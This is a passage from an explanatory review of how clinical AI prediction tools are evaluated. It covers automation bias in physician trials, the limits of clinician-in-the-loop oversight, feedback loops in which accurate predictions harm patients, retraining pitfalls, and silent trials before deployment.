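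In late 2025, Sivaraman and colleagues gave 228 US critical care physicians six complex cases based on real MIMIC-IV patients. For each case, the physicians chose among 14 to 16 treatments. Five specialists had already rated every treatment without seeing the AI system's advice, and the top-rated ones counted as optimal. The researchers randomly assigned each physician to one of three kinds of advice, and withheld it for one case to see how physicians did unaided.

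| Advice shown | Optimal decisions | Optimal decisions if physicians had always followed the advice |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47.1% | |
| One recommended treatment | 56.3% | 31.8% |
| Two or three options to consider | 47.9% | 31.2% |
| One to three options to avoid | 42.9% | 43.2% |

Physicians who saw a single recommendation did much better than they would have by following it. But the comparison that matters for patients is with physicians who had no advice, and the difference between these two groups (56.3% and 47.1%) was not statistically significant (p = 0.077). Neither of the other kinds of advice made a significant difference. The only significant difference between groups was that physicians made better decisions with a single recommendation than with a list of options to avoid.

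The physicians chose the exact treatment the system recommended in 26.8% of decisions, compared with 8.0% when unaided, and Sivaraman and colleagues found no significant difference in this shift between good and poor advice. But when the advice was poor, physicians also tended to choose a neighboring plan, for example by accepting the advice about fluids and changing the vasopressors. Those neighboring plans were far more likely to be optimal than plans further away. One physician reported thinking longer about the patient because it felt "like someone else was watching over me judging my decision".

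The system's warnings could do harm. When physicians saw a warning against a treatment that the specialists rated highly, the share who chose it fell from 15.5% to 4.1%.

The experiment used six difficult written cases. The median decision took 106 seconds, and no patient's condition changed in response. Most of the physicians worked at academic hospitals, and all had volunteered for a study about AI. The figure of 31.8% may also look worse than it should, because physicians could choose conditional plans, such as giving fluid and adding a vasopressor only if the fluid fails, but the system couldn't recommend them. The experiment therefore can't show how the system would affect survival, but it does show how poorly the system's retrospective score predicted physicians' decisions. The overall score suggested that the advice would improve care. The advice in these six cases was mostly poor,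 yet physicians who received it did no worse, and possibly better, than those without it.

### Automation bias

Other experiments have had less encouraging results. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a computer's suggestion without enough scrutiny, even when other evidence contradicts it. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, traces the idea to aviation research and describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues showed mammograms to 27 radiologists. When the supposed AI suggested the wrong category, accuracy fell from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced readers and from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced ones. The AI was fake, but its first 10 suggestions were always right, so the readers had some reason to trust it.

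Physicians trained to use AI can still be misled by its errors. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 randomised trial in Pakistan. The 44 physicians had completed 20 hours of training on AI, and each diagnosed six written cases. All could consult suggestions from ChatGPT, but for half of the physicians the researchers had planted errors in three of the six cases. Those physicians scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the others, an adjusted difference of 14 points. If the errors had no effect on the other three cases, the drop on the affected cases was about 28 points. Scores fell even though consulting the AI was optional and, according to NEJM Clinician, only about 70% of the physicians did so. The trial had no group without AI, so it compares wrong advice with right advice and can't show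 whether these physicians would have done better with no AI.

Physicians may be more likely to accept an AI's wrong answer when they think a cited source supports it. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, asked 46 physicians to answer dermatology questions, then showed them an AI's answer with its sources and let them revise their own. Physicians corrected 110 wrong answers and abandoned 23 right ones. Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%, though getting a second look at each question could explain some of the improvement. When the AI was wrong and the physician had been right, physicians who thought that no source supported the AI's answer kept their own in 23 of 25 cases, while those who thought that at least one did kept theirs in only 8 of 23. The researchers did not assign citations at random, so the questions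 with persuasive sources may also have been harder.

How common this kind of harm appears to be depends on how often the AI is wrong. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) describes a randomised crossover trial in which pathologists became less accurate by adopting a wrong AI answer in 12 of 5,264 observations, or 0.2%. But the AI was wrong in only 120 of those observations, so it misled the pathologists in about 10% of the cases where it was wrong. In another pathology experiment, *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), experts judged whether more than 25% of the cells in a sample were tumor cells. Across 560 assessments, AI advice led them to correct 29 wrong judgments and abandon 38 right ones. Time pressure didn't make these reversals more frequent, but it seemed to make the resulting errors larger.

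Some agreement with wrong advice is coincidence, because the same cases are difficult for doctors and software. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro (2026) measured this by running the AI in the background even when physicians couldn't see it. When its leading suggestion was wrong, physicians who saw the suggestion gave the same diagnosis 55.8% of the time, compared with 38.8% for those who didn't. The study had only 13 physicians, and the difference was not statistically significant. Overall, the assistant raised the share of consultations in which the right diagnosis was among the physician's top three from 62.3% to 74.6%. The comparison group had no reference materials, and one author works for the company that makes the assistant.

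A clinician can also assess a patient correctly and still follow a wrong AI estimate when choosing management. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a 2026 simulation of breast imaging, residents sometimes put a case in the correct risk category despite a misleading AI estimate. In 19.4% of those cases, they still changed the patient's management to follow the AI. Researchers measuring only diagnostic accuracy would have counted these cases as successes.

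Clinicians can also make the opposite mistake and reject correct advice. In *Artificial Intelligence‐assisted Endoscopy and Examiner Confidence*, a 2025 study of Barrett's esophagus (a condition that can lead to cancer), examiners disregarded a correct AI suggestion and reached the wrong diagnosis in 16% of cases. In the sepsis example, alerts rejected in this way would be among the 80 correct and useful ones that nobody acts on.

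Nearly all of this evidence comes from simulations, in which physicians know they are in a study and no patient can be hurt. They might be more careful with real patients, or less careful at the end of a long shift. One trial with real patients, *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, found no detectable difference between the notes of physicians with and without the chatbot's help. This is evidence against physicians copying the chatbot's output wholesale, though a comparison of notes could miss occasional bad decisions.

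### The clinician in the loop

Xu and colleagues and Tan and colleagues both promise that clinicians will remain in charge of treatment decisions. According to *The EU AI Act*, a 2026 guide for healthcare facilities, European law similarly requires human oversight of high-risk systems, and one of the main goals of that oversight must be to reduce automation bias.

A clinician's approval is a useful safeguard. A wrong dose is more dangerous if it goes straight to an infusion pump than if a doctor has to approve it first, and the physicians in the experiment by Sivaraman and colleagues improved on the advice they got. Studies of automation bias don't show that doctors simply follow a computer's recommendations.

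But a clinician in the loop can't remove the ethical concern, because such a system helps patients only by changing what clinicians do. If clinicians accept only advice they already agree with, the system can neither harm their patients nor help them. Once they let it change their minds, it can change them for the worse, so how much they protect patients depends on how well they can tell good advice from bad. In the study by Chanda and colleagues, physicians adopted correct advice in 64% of the cases they had got wrong and resisted incorrect advice in 65% of the cases they had got right. This protects patients much better than always following the advice would, but when the advice was incorrect, physicians still gave up about a third of their correct answers.

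Doctors also need to be able to object to a model's output. Duke Health's *Meaningful oversight of medical AI beyond human in the loop* summarizes a commentary that names four conditions for effective oversight: knowledge of the system, time to assess its outputs, authority to challenge them and a practical way to intervene. But Abulibdeh and colleagues (2026) argue in *Who's really in the loop?* that time pressure and institutional constraints often reduce oversight to cursory approval.

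Doctors may also have an incentive to accept the AI's answer. In *Clinician in the loop*, Toro-Tobon and colleagues (2026) imagine a doctor who examines a thyroid nodule and judges it to be a harmless cyst, while an AI tool flags it as probably cancer. If the doctor accepts the AI's answer, the patient may have an unnecessary biopsy. A doctor who overrides it has to document and justify the decision, and will look negligent if the AI turns out to be right. A doctor could therefore reasonably order the biopsy without being convinced that the nodule is cancer.

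If a system starts to underestimate risk in one group of patients, a doctor who sees a few of them each month has little chance of noticing. In *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, a 2026 experiment, requiring physicians to make their own assessment did not improve their oversight. The researchers suggest that hospitals and developers may be better placed to detect malfunctions, because they can monitor many patients at once, and may need to share accountability. A legal and policy expert interviewed for *Managing a “responsibility vacuum” in AI monitoring and governance in healthcare* compared relying on the physician to sending "everybody off the field except the goalie" in soccer.

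The clinician may also make the results worse. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* recounts a 2024 randomised trial in which physicians with access to GPT-4 had a median score of 76% on diagnostic cases and those without it 74%. GPT-4 alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians without it. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes a newer trial in which physicians did better with AI than with conventional resources but didn't clearly outperform the AI alone. Models have improved greatly since GPT-4, so the gap on written cases may now be wider.

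In such written cases, giving a doctor the final say could well make decisions less accurate. But in those cases somebody has already examined the patient, asked the right questions and written down the answers. On a ward, clinicians do that work, and they also notice when the record is wrong. Even if a hospital removed doctors from the decision, it would still need to know whether the output arrived in time, whether the data behind it were correct and whether the resulting treatment worked.

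## How an accurate prediction can still make patients worse off

A prediction about a patient can change what happens to that patient, because doctors act on it. A model trained on past records predicts how patients fare under the care that doctors gave at the time. Van Geloven, Keogh and colleagues (2024), in *The risks of risk assessment*, call this the risk "under current care". If a hospital uses the prediction to change that care, the prediction may no longer be accurate, even if it was correct for every group of patients in the records.

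### Pneumonia and asthma

The best-known example comes from a mid-1990s research project that aimed to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the rest as outpatients. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) reports that neural networks were the most accurate models in the project. On one dataset they had an AUROC of 0.86, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression, a simpler statistical method. But another system, which produced readable rules, learned that pneumonia patients with a history of asthma were less likely to die than other patients.

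The rule was true of the records because hospitals usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, where treatment worked so well that they died less often than other pneumonia patients. A later account by Caruana, *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, adds that people with asthma probably also seek help sooner when they have trouble breathing. Using the rule for triage could have sent home patients whose survival depended on intensive care. A retrospective test couldn't have caught this mistake, because the patients with asthma in the test set had also received intensive care, so the rule would have made the model more accurate on them.

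The researchers assumed that the neural networks had learned the same pattern. They knew ways to correct it, but they couldn't tell what else the networks had learned. For example, pregnant women might also have received aggressive treatment, which would have made them look safe to send home. The researchers chose logistic regression instead because they could see the weight it gave to asthma and change it. Caruana and colleagues later used records of 14,199 patients from the project to train a more accurate model that people can still inspect. That model also linked asthma to lower risk, and it did the same for chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain, perhaps for the same reason.

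Inspecting a model helps only if someone recognizes that a pattern is misleading, and even then the records don't show what should replace it. Deleting the asthma term removes asthma from the risk estimate, but Caruana and colleagues believe that patients with asthma are at much higher risk if they aren't hospitalized.

### When a harmful decision raises accuracy

If hospitals had followed the asthma rule, patients whom the model rated as low risk would have died, and later checks might have exposed the problem by showing that the model's accuracy had fallen. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) shows that a model can also harm patients while its accuracy stays the same or improves.

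In one hypothetical example, a medical center wants to give less palliative radiotherapy to patients with end-stage cancer because of the side effects. It uses a model to reserve the treatment for patients predicted to live longest, which excludes those with fast-growing tumors. But fast-growing tumors respond better to radiotherapy, so the center withholds it from the patients it would help most. Those patients die sooner, which makes the model appear to distinguish long from short survival better than before.

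In a hypothetical example, a hospital treats two groups of 100 patients, and 40% of group A and 70% of group B survive. Without treatment, only 20% of group A would survive. A model trained on the hospital's records correctly predicts that group A is less likely to survive than group B, so the hospital stops treating group A.

| Patients treated | Survivors in group A | Survivors in group B | Total deaths | AUROC |
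|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both groups | 40 | 70 | 90 | 0.65 |
| Group B only | 20 | 70 | 110 | 0.75 |

To calculate the AUROC, we pair every survivor with every patient who died. The model ranks a pair correctly if the survivor came from group B and the other patient from group A. A pair from the same group is a tie and counts as half. At first, 4,200 of the 9,900 pairs are correct and 4,500 are ties, so the AUROC is (4,200 + 2,250) ÷ 9,900, or 0.65. After the change, 5,600 of the 9,900 pairs are correct and 3,700 are ties, which gives 0.75. The AUROC rises even though twenty more patients die, because the two groups' outcomes are further apart.

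A hospital that monitored only the AUROC would conclude that the model had improved since deployment. The retrospective test could not have revealed the harm either, because the original AUROC would also have been 0.65 if 40% of group A survived without treatment. In that case, stopping treatment would have spared patients the side effects without causing the 20 deaths.

Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove their result for a simple setting. Patients either get a treatment or don't, the outcome either happens or doesn't, and one characteristic divides patients into two groups. Before using the model, doctors treated everyone or nobody. Now they treat only the group whose predicted probability of the outcome is above a threshold, and the mix of patients stays the same. Care therefore changes for only one group. The AUROC rises if that group's outcomes move away from the other group's and falls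 if they move toward them. If the treatment helps both groups and doctors reserve it for patients with a good prognosis, the AUROC can't fall.

In this setting, people who know the earlier practice can work out from the change in AUROC whether the model did harm:

| Patients doctors treat under the model | Earlier practice | If the AUROC rises | If the AUROC falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Those likely to do well | Treat everyone | Harm | Benefit |
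| Those likely to do well | Treat nobody | Benefit | Harm |
| Those likely to do badly | Treat everyone | Benefit | Harm |
| Those likely to do badly | Treat nobody | Harm | Benefit |

The table omits the model's accuracy before deployment because it doesn't affect the result. A model with an excellent AUROC, even in external validation, can do this kind of harm as easily as a mediocre one. Van Amsterdam and colleagues also ran numerical experiments with treatment effects of ordinary size, and the AUROC rose by more than 0.1 in some of the harmful cases.

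The assumptions rarely hold in real hospitals. Doctors usually treat some patients and not others, and models use many characteristics, most of which don't divide patients into two groups. Van Amsterdam and colleagues leave these cases to future work, so the table isn't a reliable guide to an ordinary ward alert. The result also holds only if doctors withhold a treatment that works or give one that does harm, so it is less of a worry for an alert that prompts effective treatment than for a model that hospitals use to ration care.

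Van Geloven and colleagues cite a review of 58 studies that predicted outcomes for patients on ECMO, a machine that takes over the work of the heart or lungs. All 58 used data only from patients who had received ECMO, yet 11 were mainly meant to help doctors decide whether to start it. A model trained only on those patients can't predict how someone would do without the machine.

Hospitals can also monitor calibration, which is how closely predicted probabilities match what happens. This would reveal the problem in the two-group example, where the model predicts that 40% of group A will survive and only 20% do. But a model that improves care also becomes miscalibrated, because patients do better than it predicted. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that in their setting a model can be well calibrated both before and after deployment only if using it made no difference to outcomes. A hospital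 therefore has to check the direction of the error and rule out other causes, such as sicker patients. It has to do this before anyone retrains the model, because a retrained model would predict 20% survival for group A and the discrepancy would disappear.

### When a useful alert looks inaccurate

Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models*, describe the opposite case, in which a model looks less accurate because doctors prevent what it predicts. An alert warns that a patient with sepsis will develop dangerously low blood pressure within six hours. Doctors give fluids and a steroid, the patient's blood pressure stays up, and the alert counts as a false alarm in the evaluation.

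In an invented example, an alert labels 100 patients high-risk and 100 low-risk. With usual care, 40% of the high-risk patients and 10% of the low-risk patients would develop low blood pressure, which gives the alert an AUROC of 0.70. Doctors then treat all the high-risk patients early, and only 15% of them develop it. The alert has prevented 25 cases, but its AUROC has fallen to 0.56 and its positive predictive value from 40% to 15%. A hospital that judged the alert by either number might turn it off.

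Van Amsterdam and colleagues suggest that poor results like those in the 2021 test of the first Epic Sepsis Model could have this kind of explanation. Late predictions are a better-supported explanation, because Kamran and colleagues measured their effect directly. Sepsis alerts can also look more accurate than they are, because they prompt the orders that define sepsis in the records. If both things happen, a change in accuracy is weak evidence of whether patients are better off.

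### Retraining on records the model has altered

When a model's accuracy falls, the usual response is to retrain it on recent records. In the blood pressure example, those records show a risk of only 15% in the high-risk group. If the hospital treats patients early when their risk is above 20%, the retrained alert no longer flags these patients. Doctors then stop treating them early, and 40% develop low blood pressure again until the next retraining restores the alert.

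In *Model updating after interventions paradoxically introduces bias*, Liley, Emerson and colleagues (2020) prove that repeated retraining can make predictions swing between two values if doctors' responses change the risk strongly enough. With weaker responses, the predictions can settle at a value that already includes their own effect. In *Holdout sets for safe predictive model updating*, Haidar-Wehbe, Emerson and colleagues (2022) explain why a settled prediction isn't necessarily good either. They imagine a patient whose risk is 50% without treatment and 10% with it, and doctors who treat more intensively when the score is higher. The score might settle at 30%, which prompts a mild treatment that leaves the risk at 30%. The prediction is accurate, but the patient gets less treatment than a risk of 50% would justify.

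Retraining can also entrench a harmful decision. In an example by Balcarcel and colleagues, a hospital doesn't offer ECMO to patients whose predicted chance of survival is below 10%. The model predicts 9% survival for patients with severe lung failure who have had a stem-cell transplant, so they don't get ECMO and die. After retraining, the model predicts 0%. Even if ECMO improves enough to save such patients, the hospital won't find out, because it no longer gives them ECMO. *The self-fulfilling prophecy in medicine* argues that predictions can obstruct learning even when they don't change the outcome. If a patient would have died anyway, doctors who withheld treatment still can't learn whether they were right.

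In *Real-world usage diminishes validity of Artificial Intelligence tools*, Vaid, Sawant and colleagues (2022) simulated model retraining with data from 130,000 patients in MIMIC-IV and a New York hospital system. In one simulation, doctors used a model that predicts death after admission to intensive care, and 5% of its correct warnings prevented a death. After one round of retraining, the model's AUROC fell from 0.82 to 0.74. With the alert set to catch 90% of deaths, specificity fell from 44% to 27%. Prevented deaths may not explain the whole drop, because the simulation also assumed that 1% of patients correctly rated as low risk died from neglect.

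One model can also affect the training of another. In a second simulation, doctors used an alert for kidney injury, and researchers later trained a new model on the resulting records to predict death. The new model's specificity was 63% if nobody had used the alert, 58% if the alert had prevented the deaths linked to kidney injury in 5% of cases, and 54% if it had done so in half. Retrospective tests will become harder to interpret as hospitals adopt more models, because future records will contain the effects of all of them.

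*Artificial intelligence and medical futility*, a 2026 article, suggests giving less statistical weight to outcomes that earlier predictions influenced. Vaid and colleagues tried two similar corrections, leaving out patients whose doctors had acted on a prediction or marking them in the data, but neither fully restored performance. Both corrections require hospitals to record when a prediction changed someone's care. The researchers recommend keeping such records, according to ACP Internist's *AI predictive models shown to be potentially unreliable over time* (2023).

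### Predicting the outcome under each treatment

Van Geloven and colleagues argue that a model meant to guide a treatment decision should predict what would happen under each option. For group A in the earlier example, it would predict 40% survival with treatment and 20% without, so the hospital could see what patients would lose without treatment. The hospital could also use these predictions to compare the groups if treatment were scarce. If 65% of group B would survive without treatment, treating 100 patients would save 5 lives in group B and 20 in group A. A hospital that wanted to save the most lives would then give priority to group A, which has the worse prognosis.

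But the hospital can't get the 20% figure from its own records, because doctors had treated everyone in group A. If the records include untreated patients, confounding by indication becomes a problem, and adding treatment to the model as another input doesn't solve it. Van Geloven and colleagues give the example of PREDICT, a model of cardiovascular risk based on more than 400,000 people in New Zealand. For one woman who smokes and takes blood pressure medication, it predicts a five-year risk of 11%. If someone changes the medication entry to "no", the predicted risk falls to 8%. The drug is unlikely to be the cause of the higher risk. People who take it have probably had high blood pressure in the past, which the model doesn't include.

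Researchers can adjust for such differences if the records contain the reasons for treatment and its start and end dates. Data from randomised trials avoid the problem, but many trials are too small for individual predictions or exclude the patients whom doctors are unsure about.

The same difficulty affects monitoring. Feng, Subbaswamy and colleagues (2023), in *Monitoring the performance of machine learning algorithms that induce feedback loops*, consider a model that predicts readmission to the hospital and prompts doctors to arrange follow-up appointments. They correct for the doctors' responses with weights like those in importance sampling. These weights work only if some patients received a treatment that was unusual for their predicted risk, and the more accurate a model is, the fewer such patients there may be. In their simulations, monitoring without a correction detected some changes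 faster than any other method but was among the slowest to detect others.

### Withholding the prediction at random

Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues propose keeping a "holdout set", a randomly chosen group of patients whose doctors don't see the score. They illustrate the idea with a score for pre-eclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy that involves high blood pressure. Doctors give aspirin to women with high scores, which lowers their risk, so a new score trained on these women's records would underestimate the danger. Women in the holdout set would get the best care available without a score, and researchers would train the next version on their records. Using women who had a score but took no aspirin wouldn't be enough, because their doctors had reasons for not giving it.

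The women without a score may receive aspirin less appropriately, which would raise their risk of pre-eclampsia. But if there are too few of them, the next version of the score will be inaccurate for everyone else. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, the total harm at the best group size grows no faster than the two-thirds power of the population. A population eight times as large would have at most about four times the harm, so the harm per person would fall. They argue that leaving out such a group can be unethical, because the alternatives spread inaccurate predictions across the whole population. Their proof initially assumes that a more accurate score leads to better outcomes, though they say they can weaken this assumption considerably.

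Random withholding can also test whether using a model helps patients. If the hospital in the two-group example had used its model for a random half of its patients, about 55% of that half would have died, compared with 45% of the other half. Counting deaths in each half would have revealed this harm, which the AUROC would not have shown.

*Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools* (2026) objects that withholding predictions in this way amounts to a perpetual or recurring randomised trial. Once clinicians rely on a tool, patients without its output may be at risk or get less than their fair share of care. The objection is strong if researchers have already shown that the tool helps patients. Without that evidence, the patients whose doctors don't see the prediction may be better off.

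## Silent trials: running the model on live patients without showing the output

In a silent trial, a hospital withholds a model's predictions from all clinicians, not just those treating a randomly chosen group. Researchers store the output while patients receive their usual care. Because nobody acts on the predictions, the trial avoids the feedback that makes deployed models so hard to monitor.

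### From frozen model to decision

Before the trial, researchers fix the model's internal settings, the score at which it raises an alert, and the code that prepares its inputs. If they kept adjusting these as results came in, they couldn't say which version had produced the final results. They should also write down beforehand what result would be good enough.

Next they connect the model to live data. *How to validate Machine Learning Models Prior to Deployment* (Tonekaboni, Morgenshtern and colleagues, 2022) sets out a plan for doing this in a 42-bed children's intensive care unit in Toronto. The model estimates the risk that a child will deteriorate, using signals from bedside monitors that can arrive late, out of order or not at all. The team built software to line up the signals and fill the gaps. They planned to check this software by replaying old recordings and comparing the results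 with those of their existing code. In a speed test, half of the data got through in under 5 seconds, but a tenth took more than a minute.

The system stores each prediction with its time and the device it came from, and the team logs failures. Researchers can use these times to check whether a warning came before the doctor acted, instead of reconstructing the order of events from old records.

In the simplest design, only researchers see the output. Tonekaboni and colleagues planned to show it to medical trainees as well, because hospital records contain no reliable label for deterioration. The trainees work in the unit but aren't responsible for patients while taking part. They go to a bedside, scan a code and record their own estimate of the child's risk before seeing the model's estimate, which they can then correct and comment on. They can also note when an apparent false alarm was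 a case in which the child was in danger and staff prevented the emergency.

Researchers then find out what happened to each patient, ideally with the help of people who haven't seen the output. This may take hours for sepsis and months for cancer. Finally, they compare the results with the standard they set at the start, then either stop, repair the model, or move on to a study in which clinicians see the output.

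Without such a standard, almost any result can pass. In *Clinically-applicable prediction of hospital stay and patient similarity retrieval in paediatric cardiology*, Rigny, Biggart and colleagues (2026) tested a model that predicts whether children with heart conditions will stay in a London hospital for more than three days. It was right for 88% of patients in the retrospective test and for 78% of 1,052 admissions in a six-month silent trial in 2024. The error rate nearly doubled, but the researchers describe the silent results as "consistent with the test set evaluations". With a minimum accuracy fixed in advance, readers could tell whether a drop of this size was acceptable.

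### A model that flagged every kidney

*The silent trial* (Kwong, Erdman and colleagues, 2022) describes a model that failed its first silent trial. The model used ultrasound images of infants with hydronephrosis, a swelling of the kidney caused by poor drainage of urine, to predict which kidneys would need surgery. Some cases resolve without surgery, but children may have ultrasounds for several years, and sometimes painful tests, before doctors know whether they need it. The team set the model's threshold to catch 90% of obstructed kidneys because they thought missing one would be especially harmful.

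The first silent trial ran from August to December 2020 at Toronto's Hospital for Sick Children. A separate research team recorded the predictions while the clinical team treated the children as usual.

| Version of the model | Test data | AUROC | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Old images | 0.90 | 92% | 69% |
| Original | First silent trial | 0.50 | 100% | 0% |
| Age and side of the body added | First silent trial | 0.51 | 100% | 0% |
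| Image format also corrected | First silent trial | 0.85 | 98% | 32% |
| Retrained on all earlier data | Second silent trial | 0.91 | 97% | 54% |

The model had perfect sensitivity in the first silent trial because it flagged every kidney. Kwong and colleagues found that the trial patients were younger than the earlier patients, at 35 weeks on average compared with 61, and that more of their obstructed kidneys were on the right. But giving the model each child's age and the side of the kidney hardly helped.

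The main fault was the file format. The team had trained the model on JPEG images, and the new images were PNG files. When they saved the new images as JPEGs before passing them to the model, the AUROC rose from about 0.5 to 0.85. More testing on the original archive could not have revealed this, because all of its images were JPEGs.

The team had used the same patients to find the fix, so the figure of 0.85 is not an independent result. They therefore retrained the model and ran a second silent trial on new data. The AUROC returned to its original level, but at the chosen threshold the model wrongly flagged 46% of the unobstructed kidneys, compared with 31% in the retrospective test. Sensitivity was at least 95% in every subgroup they could check, but the 100% for girls came from only six observations of obstructed kidneys, too few to rule out a serious weakness.

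### What live data add

Staff enter some of the information in old records too late for a live model to use. *Development of a machine learning model*, a study of demand for intensive care beds at a British hospital trust, compared two models with the trust's existing planning system. The existing system seemed better on old records, but one of the models beat it on live data. The other model lost more accuracy because it relied on patients' assessments before surgery, which were less complete in the live data than in the archive.

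Silent trials can also detect dataset shift as it happens. *From prediction to practice* describes a model that predicts which patients will miss an MRI appointment. During a 13-month silent test on 5,882 appointments, its AUROC was 0.61, down from 0.65 in the earlier validation. The model's most useful input was the recorded reason for the appointment. Staff recorded no reason for 13% to 15% of appointments between 2015 and 2019, but for only 5% to 6% by the time the hospital was acting on the predictions. A model can lose accuracy because people start filling in a form more carefully.

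Language models can also do worse on new records. In *An agentic AI system enhances clinical detection of immune-related adverse events* (2026), Gallifant, Chen and colleagues used GPT-4.1-mini to find side effects of cancer immunotherapy in doctors' notes. Its F1 score, which combines sensitivity with positive predictive value and has a maximum of 1, was 0.92 for current side effects on 263 old notes. In a three-month silent run on 884 new notes in 2025, it scored 0.72 for current side effects and 0.79 for past ones. The silent scores also cover judgments about severity, cause and certainty, so the size of the drop is approximate. The researchers attribute the drop to changes in note templates and to a wider range of patients and writing styles.

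Not every model gets worse. *Real time machine learning prediction of next generation sequencing test results* describes a model that predicts whether a genetic test will find a disease-causing mutation. In live use it had an AUROC of 0.77, about the same as the 0.78 of the blood specialists who ordered the tests. The model's 95% interval ran from 0.66 to 0.87, so it could be moderately better or worse than the specialists.

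A silent trial also shows how many alerts staff would get, even if nobody follows up the patients. Bramley, Sharman and colleagues (2026), in *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection*, ran a commercial system silently on 13,802 chest X-rays that family doctors in Greater Manchester had requested. The system can detect 124 kinds of abnormality, and each hospital must choose which ones should move an X-ray to the front of the queue. The team compared three choices:

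| Abnormalities that give priority | Share of new X-rays given priority | Share of known cancers caught |
|---|---|---|
| 18 | 11% | 91% |
| 32 | 22% | 96% |
| 41 | 38% | 97% |

The team settled on 32. The middle column comes from the silent trial and is a good guide to workload. The last column comes from 1,282 older X-rays of people with lung cancer, and the team included only those on which the original report had noted an abnormality, so the results can't show whether the software finds cancers that radiologists miss. To estimate that 4.4% of the prioritised patients would have cancer, the team assumed that 1% of all the new patients had a detectable tumour.

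### What silence leaves out

A silent trial of the hypothetical sepsis alert could measure how many alerts the model produces, what share are correct, and what share come before clinicians have recognized the sepsis. It couldn't show how often clinicians would act on the useful alerts or how many deaths earlier treatment would prevent.

*AI as an intervention* suggests measuring something close to the outcome of interest. For sepsis, researchers could measure the time between each silent alert and the first dose of antibiotics. An alert that comes three hours before the antibiotics could bring treatment forward by at most three hours, and one that comes after them couldn't speed it up at all. A silent trial can therefore rule out some benefits but can't confirm any. The accuracy it measures may also no longer apply once clinicians see the predictions.

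### The state of the guidance

Researchers have no agreed way to run these trials. *A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence*, by Lana Tikhomirov and colleagues, was published in *Nature Health* in early 2026 and covers examples published from 2015 to 2025. Of the 891 articles found, 75 met the review's criteria. These studies differed widely in what they called a silent trial, why it was run and what they reported. Nearly all gave technical measures such as the AUROC. Far fewer checked the output against what was clinically true of the patients, and those checks varied greatly in thoroughness. The studies also paid relatively little attention to the people who would use the system.

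The published trials may give too favorable a picture, because teams whose models fail in a silent trial have little reason to write a paper about it. On Adelaide University's page *Project CANAIRI*, Melissa McCradden, a co-author of the review, calls the silent trial the "algorithm graveyard", based on experience at the Toronto hospital.

McCradden leads Project CANAIRI, an international collaboration that plans to develop guidance by consensus. Its members want silent trials to cover staff, workflow, law, cost and public acceptance as well as accuracy, and they call this broader version a "translational trial". In *Artificial intelligence in context* (2025), McCradden, London and colleagues identify a major gap in local evidence of performance, equity and safety. According to Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* (2026), the guidance was still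 in development in February 2026 and there were no other formal guidelines.

McCradden wants silent trials to be mandatory before a hospital adopts an AI tool. The case is strong for large hospitals, since the Toronto kidney model would otherwise have warned doctors about every infant. A small rural hospital with few sepsis cases couldn't measure accuracy this way, but it could still check that the inputs arrive and count the alerts, which would have been enough to catch the kidney model's failure.

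### Ethics review and consent

McCradden, Anderson and colleagues (2022), in *A Research Ethics Framework for the Clinical Translation of Healthcare Machine Learning*, divide research on clinical AI into three stages, each with its own ethical justification: exploring existing data to generate hypotheses, the silent period, and prospective evaluation in patient care. On this view, a high score on past records is a hypothesis about future patients, and it justifies a silent trial more readily than clinical use. McCradden and colleagues assume that existing ethics oversight "can be adapted to health care ML", a phrase that Levi, Bernstein and Waeiss (2022) quote in their reply, *Broadening the Ethical Scope*.

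A silent trial runs the model on the records of people who are in the hospital now, and those records usually have to be identifiable so that researchers can look up the patients' outcomes. The argument that the data are public and de-identified therefore doesn't apply. The patients' treatment doesn't change, but the trial raises privacy concerns that using a public archive doesn't.

Ethics boards have nevertheless waived consent. According to Tonekaboni and colleagues, the board in Toronto did so because the risk was minimal, given that care would not change, and because the unit lacked the research staff to ask every patient. The boards overseeing the study by Gallifant and colleagues also cited minimal risk and unchanged care. Bramley and colleagues ran their trial as a "service evaluation", a category of British health service work that didn't need formal ethics approval. Similar activities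 can therefore get quite different scrutiny depending on what a hospital calls them.

The Toronto ethics statement also says that "no patients were included in this silent trial stage", although the plan was to assess up to 1,200 patients. This repeats, for a silent trial, the argument that no patient was treated. But the board waived consent, which it would not have needed to do if the trial had included no patients.

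The waivers seem reasonable, but hospitals can tell patients what they are doing without asking each one for permission. Rahimzadeh, Jaffe and Spector-Bagdady (2023), in *Data Procurement and Consent*, suggest hospital-level openness about data use. AIM's *Ethical standards for AI clinical trials* goes further and argues that researchers must at least inform patients when an AI under study may affect decisions about their care. A properly silent model doesn't affect those decisions, so a general notice is probably enough.

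Some patients would want to know about a silent trial. When Kwong and colleagues surveyed 44 families, 68% supported the use of AI in their child's care. The others worried that it would replace contact with the doctor, or felt they knew too little about it.

### Patients whom the hidden model flags correctly

Suppose a silent model correctly flags a patient for sepsis at noon, but the warning stays on the investigators' server. The doctors don't recognize the sepsis until six, and the patient dies.

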